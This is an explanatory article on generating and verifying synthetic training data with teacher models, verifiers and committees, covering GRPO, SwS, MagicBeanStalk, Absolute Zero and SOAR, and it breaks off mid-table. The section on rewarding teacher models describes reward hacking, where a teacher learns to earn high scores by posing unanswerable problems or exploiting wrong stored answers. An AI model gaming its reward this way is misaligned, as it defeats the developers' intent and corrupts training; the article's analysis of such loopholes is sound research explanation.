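# Using teacher models and model committees to generate and verify synthetic training data

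## What are teacher models, model committees and verified synthetic data?

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generated in whole or in part. Lambert calls this definition very broad in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models. The model that writes the data is the teacher model, and the model that trains on it is the student model. A teacher can write problems, worked solutions, or feedback on the student's own attempts. Teachers make mistakes, so developers often place a verifier between teacher and student, which is any procedure, program, model or person that accepts or rejects an item. Some developers write or check the data with a committee, which is a group of models whose outputs or verdicts they combine. Data is "verified" if it has passed some verifier, and how much assurance that gives depends on the verifier.

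The practice grew out of distillation, which transfers what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces distillation to 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained small networks to match the output probabilities of large ones, and to 2016, when Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush trained a student on whole sequences of text from a teacher. The first chat models still relied on people for good answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) lists Self-Instruct and WizardLM among the earlier methods that took training beyond hand-made datasets. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford dataset, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Lambert considers GPT-4 the turning point because earlier models were too unreliable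 to write or supervise data. Model-written text has since spread to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduced SYNTH, an open, entirely synthetic pre-training corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open models, describes a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The use of synthetic data has grown despite fears of model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output.

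Most of those 10 trillion tokens went into training unchecked. The K2 Team did not run the generated code or compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers, which are stored with the problems and treated as correct. In later reinforcement learning, a verifier scored each outcome. Following a single problem is the easiest way to see why the developers skipped checking at one stage and depended on it at another.

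### One problem through the pipeline

Suppose a student model keeps failing at arithmetic in which one percentage change follows another. This is a capability gap, meaning a kind of task that the student fails at and its developers want it to learn. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that could address this gap from start to finish. The problem and the counts below are invented, but the steps and thresholds come from the paper.

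The pipeline begins with a topic. It collects problems that the student failed in a preliminary round of training, extracts the concepts behind them (here "percentage increase", "percentage decrease" and "price"), and allots more new problems to the categories with higher failure rates. The teacher then receives a category and a few concepts and writes a problem:

> A coat costs $80. A shop raises the price by 25 per cent, then cuts the new price by 25 per cent. What does the coat cost now?

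The teacher's instructions rule out multiple-choice, multi-part and proof questions, which fit badly with automatic checking of a final answer.

Next, language models rate the problem several times on how well it covers the concepts, whether it is factually accurate and whether it can be solved. A single "bad" rating or too few "perfect" ratings will disqualify it. Liang and colleagues used two models as raters, which is a very small committee. One of them had also written the problems, so it was a less independent rater than the other, and even different models tend to share some of their mistakes.

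The problem still needs a reference answer. The pipeline gets one by self-consistency, which means sampling many answers from a model and keeping the most common one. Say a strong reasoning model answers the coat problem sixteen times, and a program that recognises equivalent forms (75, 75.00, 150/2) counts thirteen answers of $75 and three of $80. The pipeline stores $75, with agreement of 81 per cent, above the 50 per cent that Liang and colleagues require. Self-consistency often helps. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 51.7 to 60.9 per cent when the most common of 64 answers counted as its answer. But self-consistency measures correctness only indirectly, through agreement. If thirteen samples had made the easy mistake of assuming that the two changes cancel out, the pipeline would have stored $80 with the same 81 per cent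 agreement. The sixteen samples are not a committee, since they all come from one model.

The pipeline checks difficulty last. The student attempts the problem several times, and the pipeline records the student's solve rate, the share of attempts that are correct. Liang and colleagues give 25 to 75 per cent as an example of the range to keep. If the student solves the coat problem in two of eight attempts, the solve rate is 25 per cent, just high enough for the problem to go into the training set.

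Even in this short chain, "the teacher" is a role that several models fill. One wrote the problem and another supplied the answer.

### The problem, the answer and the reasoning

Three parts of a synthetic item can be wrong, and a check on one of them may reveal nothing about the others.

The problem may be unclear or inconsistent, or lack a definite answer, in which case it is not well-posed. If the teacher omits the starting price, the coat problem has no numerical answer, but models may answer it anyway. Several of them could assume a price of $100 and agree on $93.75, and a pipeline that checks only for agreement would treat this as a good sign.

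The final answer may be wrong although the problem is sound, as with a stored answer of $80.

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Here is an example for the coat problem: 25 per cent of 80 is 20, so the price rises to $100; a cut of 25 per cent means $25 off; the coat costs $75. The second step confuses a percentage with a number of dollars, and gives the right result only because the price happened to be $100. Comparing final answers will not catch this mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that whether accepting such a solution counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, the verifier should reject it.

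### Imitating solutions and rewarding attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student to imitate worked solutions by adjusting its parameters so that, given the problem, each next token of the solution becomes more probable. *DeepSeekMath* describes several training methods with one formula, which includes a coefficient for how strongly each piece of text affects the student. For supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so the dollars-for-per-cent solution gets the same weight as a good one. Developers can use reference answers to remove bad solutions beforehand, but the method doesn't require reference answers.

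In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the student receives a problem without a worked solution and writes its own attempts. A verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that gave a fixed reward for a verifiably correct response and nothing for any other, on roughly 30,000 prompts with known labels or checkable constraints. For a mathematics problem, the check usually compares the student's final answer with a stored reference answer. Almost all of the training signal therefore comes from the reference answer, so Liang and colleagues are wary of reusing older synthetic datasets. Developers built most of those for imitation and rarely verified the answers rigorously.

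RLVR doesn't need a stored answer when a program can check any answer directly. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a model write both the puzzles and the programs that check them. In one puzzle, the student must find the path from corner to corner of a number grid with the lowest total. The program generates the grid and computes the lowest total itself. The student's training therefore depends on the model having written the program correctly.

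### Why problems that are too easy or too hard teach nothing

RLVR needs a rule for turning a set of right and wrong marks into a change in the student. The rule in widest use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The student attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for that attempt, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if not. The mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at the problem. Training makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

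For the coat problem, the eight rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation of ones and zeros is √(mean × (1 − mean)), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, and each of the rare successes has three times the weight of each failure.

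If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so r − mean is 0 for every attempt. The same happens if all eight succeed, since every reward and the mean are then 1. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so in practice the formula includes a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the student learns nothing from the problem, however much compute it took to generate the attempts.

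Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the strength of the update between these extremes. When k of G attempts are correct, it is √(k(G − k))/G. With eight attempts, that is 0.50 for four correct, 0.43 for two, 0.33 for one and zero for none. If the student's true solve rate is p, the chance of a unanimous group (all correct or all wrong), which produces no update, is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is under 1 per cent for a problem the student solves half the time, and about 66 per cent for one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Across 215,608 problems with measured solve rates in the dataset Big-Math, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44 per cent. A difficulty filter is meant to avoid that waste. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups during training and samples others.

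Whether a problem is too hard depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run. A problem that the student solves 5 per cent of the time can teach it a good deal if it makes enough attempts. Bay and Yearick calculate that it takes 69 attempts at such a problem to recover 95 per cent of the update that unlimited attempts would give, compared with 11 for a problem the student solves half the time. A problem that the student never solves may still be useful in supervised fine-tuning, where the teacher supplies the solution.

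The same arithmetic shows how a wrong reference answer harms training. If the stored answer to the coat problem is $80 instead of $75, and the student's eight attempts give $75 twice and $80 six times, the verifier marks the six wrong attempts as correct. Each wrong attempt gets about +0.58, and each correct one gets −1.73. Training then pushes the student away from the correct answer, with the strongest push on the two correct attempts.

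### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can fail in two directions, which much of the literature calls false positives and false negatives.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good item** | Correct decision | **False rejection**: the student writes "75 dollars after both changes" and the program does not recognise it as 75 |
| **Bad item** | **False acceptance**: the coat problem passes although the starting price is missing | Correct decision |

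The effect of an error depends on where in the pipeline it happens. When developers filter data, a false rejection discards a usable problem, but the teacher can write another. A false acceptance puts a faulty problem or answer into the training set, where the student may train on it many times. During RLVR, both errors directly affect the student's reward. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that a student whose correct answer the verifier rejects is "penalised for behaviour it should be rewarded for".

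Different types of verifier tend to make different errors. A rule-based verifier, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes it, uses a large set of hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and it can reject a correct answer over something as small as a change of units. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary words in the student's answer or the reference answer as the main cause of such rejections. A model judge, which is a language model asked to say whether an item is correct or good, handles variations in wording better but tends to approve too many items. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the model judge accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones.

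A false-acceptance rate of 33.6 per cent means that about a third of the wrong answers are accepted, not that a third of the accepted answers are wrong. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how many of the teacher's answers were wrong to begin with. If 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, a judge with the error rates above would accept about 67 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so roughly 9 per cent of the accepted data would be wrong. If 80 of every 100 are wrong, as might happen with problems near the limit of the teacher's ability, the same judge would accept about 17 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, so more than 60 per cent of the "verified" data would be wrong.

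## How can a student model's weaknesses decide which problems the teacher writes?

The coat problem's developers started from a capability gap they already knew about. Usually, developers have to find the gaps from the student's results on existing problems, then turn those failures into instructions for a teacher. Methods differ in what they count as a failure and in how much of the failed problem they give the teacher. *SwS*, whose steps the coat problem followed, gives the teacher only a topic and some concepts.

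### How SwS finds a weakness

Liang and colleagues first give the student a 200-step trial run of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with known answers. Students of up to 7 billion parameters (7B) train on MATH-12k, a set of 12,000 competition problems. Larger students soon stopped improving on that set, so they train on a mixture of 17,545 problems instead. The student attempts each problem eight times in every epoch (one pass through the data), and the pipeline records the solve rate.

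A problem counts as a weakness if the student's solve rate stays below 50 per cent in every epoch and trends downward over the epochs. A problem with successive solve rates of 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8 qualifies, but one with 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8 does not, because the student is already learning it. A problem that the student fails on every attempt in every epoch has a flat trend, so strictly it doesn't qualify, although Liang and colleagues describe their test as catching problems that the student consistently fails. The test picked out 915 problems for the 7B student and 1,905, about 11 per cent of the total, for the 32B student.

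Testing the student once, before any training, would take less compute. Liang and colleagues tried this and found that the untrained model failed many problems that it mastered after a little reinforcement learning, so those failures were poor evidence of a lasting weakness. A student fine-tuned for one epoch on human-written solutions did even worse than the untrained one. The trial run also serves as training, since the second stage continues from the model it produces.

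### From failed problems to new ones

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, extracts concepts from the failed problems and later writes the new problems. The pipeline picks one concept at random, then adds others, favouring those that often appear with the concepts already chosen or are close to them in meaning. It combines concepts only within a category, which avoids nonsensical mixtures but also rules out problems that combine, for example, geometry and probability.

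The pipeline shares out its budget by failure rate:

problems for a topic = total budget × (failure rate of the topic / sum of the failure rates of all topics)

Suppose the teacher writes 40,000 problems, divided among topics in proportion to the student's failure rates, which are 10 per cent in algebra, 30 per cent in geometry and 20 per cent in number theory. The rates add up to 60, so algebra gets 40,000 × 10/60 ≈ 6,667 problems, geometry gets 20,000 and number theory gets 13,333. The split doesn't depend on how many problems were used to estimate each rate, so a topic with 6 failures in 20 problems gets as large a share as one with 600 failures in 2,000, although the first estimate is much less reliable.

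The experiments started with a budget of a million problems, of which 40,000 went into training. Quality rating was the strictest filter, removing 78 per cent of the problems in the 32B run. Many of the rejected problems contained long hints, needed physics, or asked more than one question. One describes a triangle with a side of length 4 between angles of 60 and 90 degrees, and a side of length 7 opposite the 60-degree angle. Liang and colleagues fault it for having several parts, but the triangle is also impossible, because the ratio of the two sides would have to be √3, about 1.73, and 7/4 is 1.75.

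A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then labelled the answers for the 32B student, and a smaller model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, labelled them for students of up to 7B. The final filter kept problems with solve rates of 25 to 75 per cent, which were about 35 per cent of those it tested. The student trained for another 600 steps on a mix of the original and new problems.

### What SwS gained

The baseline in the table below is the same student, trained for the same number of extra steps on the original problems alone. Scores are percentages averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. Two of these are tests from different years of AIME, a US school competition, with only 30 problems each, so their single-run scores are noisy. The last column replaces the single-run AIME scores with the 32-run averages that Liang and colleagues also report.

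| Student | Baseline | SwS | Gain (points) | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9 | 58.3 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The correction matters most for the 32B model, whose AIME 2025 score rose by 33.3 points in a single run but by 7.2 points over 32 runs.

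A larger doubt is that the SwS students had 40,000 additional problems and the baseline students had none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of targeting from the effect of new material. A student that has been through the same 12,000 problems many times might benefit from almost any new ones. Liang and colleagues also retested the 7B student on the problems it had consistently failed. After SwS training, it solved more of them than the baseline did, with the largest difference (20 per cent) in intermediate algebra, even though it had trained on each original problem only about a quarter as often. This is encouraging, but more algebra practice of any kind might have had the same effect.

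It also matters which model writes the new problems. When a 14B student did every job in the pipeline, from writing problems to labelling answers, the average gain was only 1.2 points. The student solved nearly half of its own problems on every attempt, and it rated them more generously than the two larger models rated theirs in the standard pipeline.

### Targeted problems against equal numbers of untargeted ones

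Of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a test with existing problems comes closest to separating the two effects. They added 40,000 problems from Big-Math to the 7B student's training set, choosing them either for similarity to its failures or at random. The student did better with the targeted problems. But it quickly learned to solve the random ones every time and then learned nothing more from them, so the advantage may have come from difficulty as much as from subject matter.

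In *EvoOptiGraph*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison with synthetic problems. Their student, an 8B model, learns optimisation modelling, which means reading a description of, say, a delivery-planning problem and writing code that a solver can use to find the cheapest plan. Each description has an underlying graph that links the quantities to be chosen with the constraints on them. In each round, the pipeline tests the student, then fits a classifier that predicts failure from features of the graph, such as the number of variables or the proportion that must be whole numbers. The features most associated with failure form a profile, and the generator favours new problems that resemble it.

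Three versions of the student had the same warm-up, reinforcement learning recipe and number of new problems per round. The version with targeting averaged 78.1 per cent over six benchmarks. The version whose generator favoured difficult and varied problems, without using the profile, averaged 67.3 per cent, and the version with randomly chosen problems averaged 64.8 per cent.

The 10.8-point difference is large, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, the average gives a benchmark of 18 problems the same weight as one of 545, and pooling all 1,108 problems reduces the difference to about 7 points. Second, difficulty was measured by solver statistics such as running time, which may not match what the student finds hard. The weakness profile was the only part of the selection that depended on the student, so its benefit again combines the effect of choosing the right kinds of problem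 with the effect of choosing the right level.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a smaller effect on general benchmarks. Without weakness profiling, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score fell from 45.2 to 43.2 per cent. More than half of that loss was on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

### The failed topic and the missing skill

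A student model can fail a geometry problem because it makes an algebra mistake. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about an ellipse with an unknown constant k. The student got through the geometry and reached an equation equivalent to √(k − 1) = 1, which gives k = 2. It then wrongly simplified the equation to a statement that is true for every k and concluded that k could not be determined. In the paper's method, a teacher model reads the faulty solution, names the missing skill (here, solving equations), and writes a short equation to solve. A teacher that looks for similar problems will instead write another one about ellipses.

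The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on sets of 9,500 problem–solution pairs, so quantity can't explain the differences. GPT-4o-mini was the teacher. Scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 30.5 | 39.4 |
| Original problems with extra rewritten solutions | 31.7 | 39.9 |
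| New problems similar to the failed ones | 33.0 | 41.6 |
| New problems on the missing skills | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| Existing problems on the missing skills | 36.5 | 44.1 |

In the last row, existing problems chosen for the missing skills did almost as well as new ones, so most of the gain came from diagnosing those skills and little from the teacher's writing. Basic algebra headed the list of missing skills, and both families of student models lacked most of the skills on it.

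This is the best evidence that the problems' content matters, because the similarity-based set started from the same failures. However, its problems were not matched to the others by solve rate.

### Rewriting the teacher's instructions

A pipeline can keep revising the teacher's prompt until the student struggles with the resulting problems, instead of naming a topic or skill. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) does this with problems written as short programs for SymPy, a computer algebra system. The prompt starts as little more than an instruction to modify the program. In each step, the teacher writes a batch of 16 problems and the student attempts them. A model then criticises the batch in words and revises the prompt to produce problems that the student gets wrong, with limits on length and irrelevant detail so that these are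 not what makes the problems hard. After a few steps, the prompts include requests for features such as fractions, extra variables and more stages of reasoning.

SymPy solves the program behind each new problem, and the teacher rewrites that program as a word problem. The computed answer is therefore right for the program, but the teacher can misstate the program when putting it into words. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check for such errors.

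The control was the same pipeline with the unrevised prompt. For a 1.5B student trained with GRPO, revising the prompt raised the average over seven benchmarks from 52.6 to 54.7 per cent. Nearly half of that gain came from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems. For other combinations of student size and training algorithm, the gain was 1.2 to 2.4 points. When the teacher rewrote the word problems directly, without SymPy, revising the prompt helped in two of four cases and hurt in the other two.

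Variety may explain part of this. When the teacher edits a story about Liza buying butter for cookies, it tends to keep Liza and the butter, but when it works from a program, it invents a new story each time. With the revised prompts, the average distance between ten variants of the same problem was 0.37 with SymPy and 0.07 without it.

### Taking unsolved problems apart

Problems that the student never solves are the clearest sign of a gap, but they are useless for GRPO. In *Socratic-Geo* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes a new problem when the student fails every attempt at an existing one. It edits the code that draws the geometry diagram so that the student has to use whatever it missed. For example, when one student ignored a given 60-degree angle, the teacher added a point that forced the student to use it. A student trained on data built from 108 starting problems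 averaged 49.1 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the best rival dataset. The teacher, the data and the targeting all differed in that comparison, so the gain may not come from targeting alone.

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains more fully how to use unsolved problems. The researchers pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and had the student, an open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b, attempt each one eight times. It solved more than 80 per cent of them every time and 6.3 per cent not at all, so it could learn only from the 12.2 per cent that it solved on some attempts. The unsolved problems show most directly what the student lacks, although a filter would discard them. Of 98 problems that the student had failed on all eight attempts, it solved 78 at least once when shown one easier, related problem with its solution.

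The method has four steps:

1. A group of teacher models attempts the unsolved problem until one of them reaches the known answer.
2. The teacher splits the problem into up to three easier ones. The pipeline keeps the split only if seeing the parts, with solutions, helps some student model solve the whole. It then splits the parts in the same way, up to three levels deep.
3. The teacher writes harder variants of the smallest parts and combines them, level by level, into new problems with the same structure as the original.
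4. The pipeline keeps a new problem if the student solves it on one to seven of eight attempts and finishes at least one correct attempt within the length limit.

If the coat problem were too hard for a student, its parts might be a 25 per cent rise on $80 and a 25 per cent cut from $100. The teacher would make each part harder and then combine them into a new two-stage problem.

The main alternative to MagicBeanStalk is direct synthesis, in which the teacher is given the unsolved problem with its solution and writes variations. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable new problem from 74.7 per cent of about 1,250 unsolved problems, compared with 43.8 per cent for direct synthesis. After equal amounts of training, the student averaged 69.2 per cent on four competition benchmarks with MagicBeanStalk, 63.9 with direct synthesis and 65.3 with the original problems. Both methods started from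 the same unsolved problems, so the difference between them comes from how the teacher used those problems, and the comparison does not include untargeted variation as a control.

The results of the larger training runs are less clear. They raised the average over eight benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8 per cent, but filtering the existing problems for difficulty, without synthesizing new ones, raised it to 67.0. The student was limited to 16,000 tokens per answer in these tests. With 32,000 tokens, the advantage over the untrained model shrank from more than 8 points to 1.5, so much of the gain seems to have come from finishing answers within the token limit. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, however, the advantage at 32,000 tokens was still 10.9 points.

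Lu and colleagues also retested the student on the 1,250 unsolved problems that started the process. After training with MagicBeanStalk, it solved 25.0 per cent of them at least once in eight attempts, only slightly more than the 23.2 per cent it solved after direct synthesis. The untrained model solved 9.5 per cent when it tried again, so some of the apparent gaps were bad luck. MagicBeanStalk's problems also helped a different model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, whose average rose from 72.4 to 77.9 per cent although nobody had refiltered the problems for it. At least some of their value must therefore come from being good, hard problems, regardless of the student.

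### Choosing the difficulty

Difficulty is a factor in all of these comparisons, and two groups have varied difficulty alone. Liang and colleagues trained their 7B student on 40,000 synthetic problems at each of three difficulty levels. The student improved fastest when trained on problems it had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, but then stopped improving. It improved more slowly but for longest when trained on problems it had solved in one to four attempts.

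In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in programming, with an 8B student and 3,036 problems per difficulty level. Medium problems gave the best balance. Easy ones brought quick gains, mostly limited to easy benchmark questions, and the student solved hard ones so rarely that it learned slowly. The two results may not conflict, because Sancaktar and colleagues measured difficulty with gpt-oss-120b in a low-effort mode, and a problem that was hard for that model was probably even harder for the student.

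A low solve rate can also mean that a problem is broken. Liang and colleagues show one in which D is the midpoint of BC but BD is 3 longer than DC. The pipeline's answer was 15/2, which the student never gave. They present another problem, with a solve rate of 6.25 per cent, as merely hard, but it is also impossible because it requires a line through the centre of a circle to be tangent to that circle. A minimum solve rate of 25 per cent removes both, and lowering it to collect harder problems would let in more broken ones.

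Solve rates also depend on the student and the conditions. In a subset of their corpus that excluded many easy problems, Lu and colleagues found that switching to another student moved 32.3 per cent of the problems between "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1 to 10.6 per cent. A developer who reuses someone else's difficulty labels may therefore select problems that suit a different student.

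### Linked chains of problems

Easier versions of a hard problem might help a student model learn to solve it. Sancaktar and colleagues tested this with 1,012 chains of three programming problems each. In one chain, the easy problem asks for the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one for the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one for such a sector at every point of a network. The teacher started from the hard problem and worked down to the easier ones, so that they would be real components of it. The control set had the same number of problems and the same spread of difficulty, but the problems were unrelated.

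Students trained on the chains solved more of the medium and hard problems in their training set, but the differences on outside benchmarks were marginal. The chains helped modestly when training moved in sharp stages from easy to hard, and inconsistently when it mixed the levels. The unrelated problems were a demanding control because they were more varied, and that variety may have helped about as much as the links in the chains.

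When the teacher worked in several rounds and could revise a problem after seeing a summary of the attempts to solve it, about four times as many problems passed filtering as when it wrote the same number independently.

### What each method can miss

Each method sees only the kind of failure that it measures:

| Method | What it counts as a gap | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SwS (Liang and colleagues) | A problem with a solve rate that stays below 50 per cent and falls | The step that went wrong; right answers from wrong reasoning |
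| Skill targeting (He, Panigrahi and colleagues) | A skill that the teacher finds missing in a faulty solution | Skills outside its fixed list; the teacher's own misdiagnoses |
| EvoOptiGraph (Kang and colleagues) | Structural features common among failed problems | Trouble with the wording of a problem |
| Prompt revision (Yeo and colleagues) | Wrong answers to newly written problems | Problems that resist symbolic form; whether an error is typical or a quirk |
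| MagicBeanStalk (Lu and colleagues) | A problem unsolved in eight attempts | Problems that none of the teachers can solve either |
| Stepping stones (Sancaktar and colleagues) | Failures of a stand-in model | Weaknesses peculiar to the student in training |

All these methods also depend on their starting problems. If no problem in the trial set requires a skill, the trial can't reveal that the student lacks it. In SwS, for example, a topic absent from the trial set has no failure rate, so it gets no new problems. Kang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their generator builds every problem from 53 families of optimisation problem, and although it combines families, it can't produce problems far outside them.

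Testing the student on different problems can reveal new gaps. He, Panigrahi and colleagues trained a student on the skills it lacked on MATH, but it improved by only 1 to 2 points on a set of altered, harder MATH problems. They then diagnosed its failures on a sample of those harder problems and trained it again, still with material drawn from MATH, and it gained a further 3 to 4 points. MATH already contained adequate training material, but the first diagnosis had missed some of what the student needed from it.

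## What should a teacher model be rewarded for?

SwS and the other methods described so far steer the teacher through its instructions, mostly without changing its parameters. Developers can also train the teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher writes a problem, the problem gets a score, and training makes the teacher more likely to write the kinds of problem that score highly. The choice of score matters a great deal because the teacher can learn to score well in ways the developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

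The developers want a better student, and they can measure that directly by training the student on the new problems and testing it. But each score then requires a training run, so most methods reward the teacher for something that takes less compute to measure. Some reward problems that the student solves only part of the time. Others reward difficulty, but only after a verifier has accepted the problem.

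### Rewarding problems that the student sometimes solves

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, score each problem by the student's solve rate:

reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1

reward = 1 − solve rate otherwise

With eight attempts, the teacher's reward for a problem is 0.875 if the student solves it once, 0.5 if it solves it four times and 0.125 if it solves it seven times. The reward is highest for problems that the student only just manages to solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty. A student trained with GRPO would get its strongest update from a problem it solves half the time, so the problems with the highest reward are not quite the best ones for the student.

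In Absolute Zero, one model plays both teacher and student. As teacher, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the reference answers are correct by construction. Absolute Zero discards any program that crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. As student, the model must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

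The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its own input. Training from that example raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average over code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the training tasks were all about code. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points with this method, compared with 4.5 from training on human-curated problems.

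Python can't check an ordinary word problem this way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a "Challenger" and a "Solver" from the same base model, with no outside data, and trains the Challenger to write problems near the limit of the Solver's ability. The Solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer. The "solve rate" therefore measures how often the Solver gives its most common answer, and a confusing problem that produces varied answers can be mistaken for a hard one. Huang and colleagues report a gain of 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base on general, non-mathematical benchmarks after three rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the loop but shows the Challenger some human-written problems and trains the Solver on a mixture of human and synthetic ones.

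### What an unsolvable problem earns

Suppose the student makes eight attempts at each of five problems. The counts below are invented, and the last column assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Problem | Attempts that match the stored answer | 1 − solve rate | Absolute Zero's rule | 1 − solve rate, if verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and fairly easy | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sound and hard | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
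| Sound but beyond the student | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No definite answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong stored answer | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |

If the teacher's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, a problem with no answer earns the maximum, since every attempt at it fails. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, call this a critical flaw in simple self-play, where one model learns by setting problems for another.

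Absolute Zero gives no reward for problems that the student never solves, so the teacher can't earn reward by posing impossible ones. This also rules out sound problems that are too hard for now. The rule doesn't protect against a wrong reference answer that the student sometimes reproduces. If the pipeline had stored $80 for the coat problem instead of the correct $75, and the student answered $75 seven times and $80 once, the teacher would earn 0.875 instead of 0.125. Absolute Zero avoids this error only because Python computes the reference answers.

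A verifier closes both loopholes to the extent that it is reliable, but the teacher can still learn to write faulty problems that the verifier tends to accept, or valid problems that are useless. Rewarding the student's measured progress should avoid all of this, because the teacher earns nothing for a bad problem unless it helps the student with real ones. The main difficulties are that progress is noisy, since a student's score can rise by luck, and that measuring it takes a lot of compute.

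### How SOAR measures progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, tested a progress reward with a method called SOAR. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, attempt each of the 5,000 problems in MATH's test set 128 times, and kept the 719 that it never solved. They used 359 of these for training and held back the other 360 for the final test. They avoided MATH's official training problems because the model solved 60 per cent of them but only 37 per cent of the test problems, which suggested that some of the training problems were already in its training data.

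Two copies of the model then serve as teacher and student. Each step of the teacher's training works like this:

1. The teacher writes four sets of 64 problems with answers. It never sees the hard problems, and the pipeline checks its output only for format.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set by reinforcement learning, for ten updates.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the real hard problems. The reward for the set is the copies' average accuracy minus the student's accuracy before the ten updates.
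4. Training makes the problems in the better sets more probable. All 64 problems in a set share the same reward.
5. The student returns to its earlier state, unless the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01. In that case, a copy trained on the best set becomes the new student, and the set joins a growing collection.

Suppose the student solved one of the 64 hard problems before training, and its four copies solve one, two, two and three afterward. Average accuracy rises from 1/64 to 2/64, so the set earns a reward of about 0.016. A promotion requires an average gain of only about two-thirds of a problem. Each set needs several students because these differences are so small.

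Promotion keeps the teacher from earning the same reward repeatedly, because problems that teach what the improved student already knows earn little. In one run, the teacher's reward fell after each promotion and later recovered as the teacher found problems that suited the improved student.

Early in the project, Sundaram and colleagues tried showing the teacher some sample problems, but it often ended up copying them.

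### What SOAR's problems were worth

No run had more than four promotions, so each collection held at most 256 problems. Sundaram and colleagues tested the collections by training fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, on the held-back problems. HARP is another set of competition problems, filtered the same way.

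| Training data | Hard MATH problems (%) | Hard HARP problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 7.5 | 6.4 |
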